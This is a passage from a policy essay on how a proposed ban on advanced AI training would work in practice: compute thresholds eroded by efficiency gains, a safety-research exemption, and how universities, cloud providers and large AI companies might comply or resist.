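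A limit on computation alone may not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a training run of 8.4 × 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ now. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it reached ordinary university work, unless they also stopped the research that makes training more efficient. The limit on computation would therefore depend on a ban on efficiency research, which is harder to define clearly. A threshold alone might be enough for a short pause, but Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt lasting decades.

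#### A margin of caution may be worth its cost

The remaining reply is that losing some research is acceptable. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, but if it is anywhere near 10 per cent, a few abandoned theses would matter very little by comparison.

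Extra caution adds safety only when the abandoned work would have added danger. A laboratory that stopped looking for cheaper ways to train general models might well reduce the risk. A hospital that gave up a program for reading X-rays would not, and abandoning a project on detecting deception in AI models could increase it. People who think the danger is very high therefore have the most reason to want the ban to exempt safety research by name.

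If safety research were exempt, companies would call their work safety research to qualify. The exemption might have to depend on what a project does, or on prior approval, and the compliance office would again have to make judgements. An exemption still seems better than leaving safety researchers to guess whether the ban covers their work.

### Where the comparison with universities breaks down

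Most of the pressure in the earlier cases came through federal funding. The companies that train the largest AI models pay for them mainly with revenue and private investment, so losing federal grants would have little effect on them. A ban would need other penalties, which the American bill includes.

University computer scientists still depend heavily on funding from federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation. University compliance offices might therefore fear losing federal grants as well as facing the ban's penalties, even if the ban contained no provision on grants.

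A university may also need a company's permission to run its experiment. If the interpretability group owned 16 H100s, its run would take about two months at the chips' full rated speed and longer in practice, so it would probably prefer to rent more chips from a cloud provider. Under the MIRI draft, hosting prohibited research or providing controlled chips for it also counts as assistance. The provider would know less about the project than the university and earn little from it, so its lawyers could refuse a run that the university had approved.

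The largest firms might react quite differently. Uncertainty can weaken compliance as well as strengthen it, depending partly on how much an institution gives up by being cautious. A university that gives up one model keeps its other research, but a company that exists to build the most capable AI would be giving up its main business, perhaps to a rival that carried on. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as facing a collective action problem, and Casar said that some people in the industry resist a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Kessler's complaint that companies treat export controls as a cost of doing business suggests that fines would not be enough.

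No company could treat its own dissolution that way if it believed the threat. But officials might hesitate to close one of the country's most valuable companies over a disputed definition, and the company's lawyers would know that. The threat of prison for executives might be easier to believe.

There are also reasons to think companies would obey. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Employees who want a ban would be well placed to report a breach, and the MIRI draft relies partly on whistleblowers. The largest training runs also need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from inspectors.

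A company would find it much easier to dispute a definition based on capability than one based on a count of operations. It could hire experts to argue that its new model did not match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and keep training while they argued. A university group facing the same definition might not apply for a grant.
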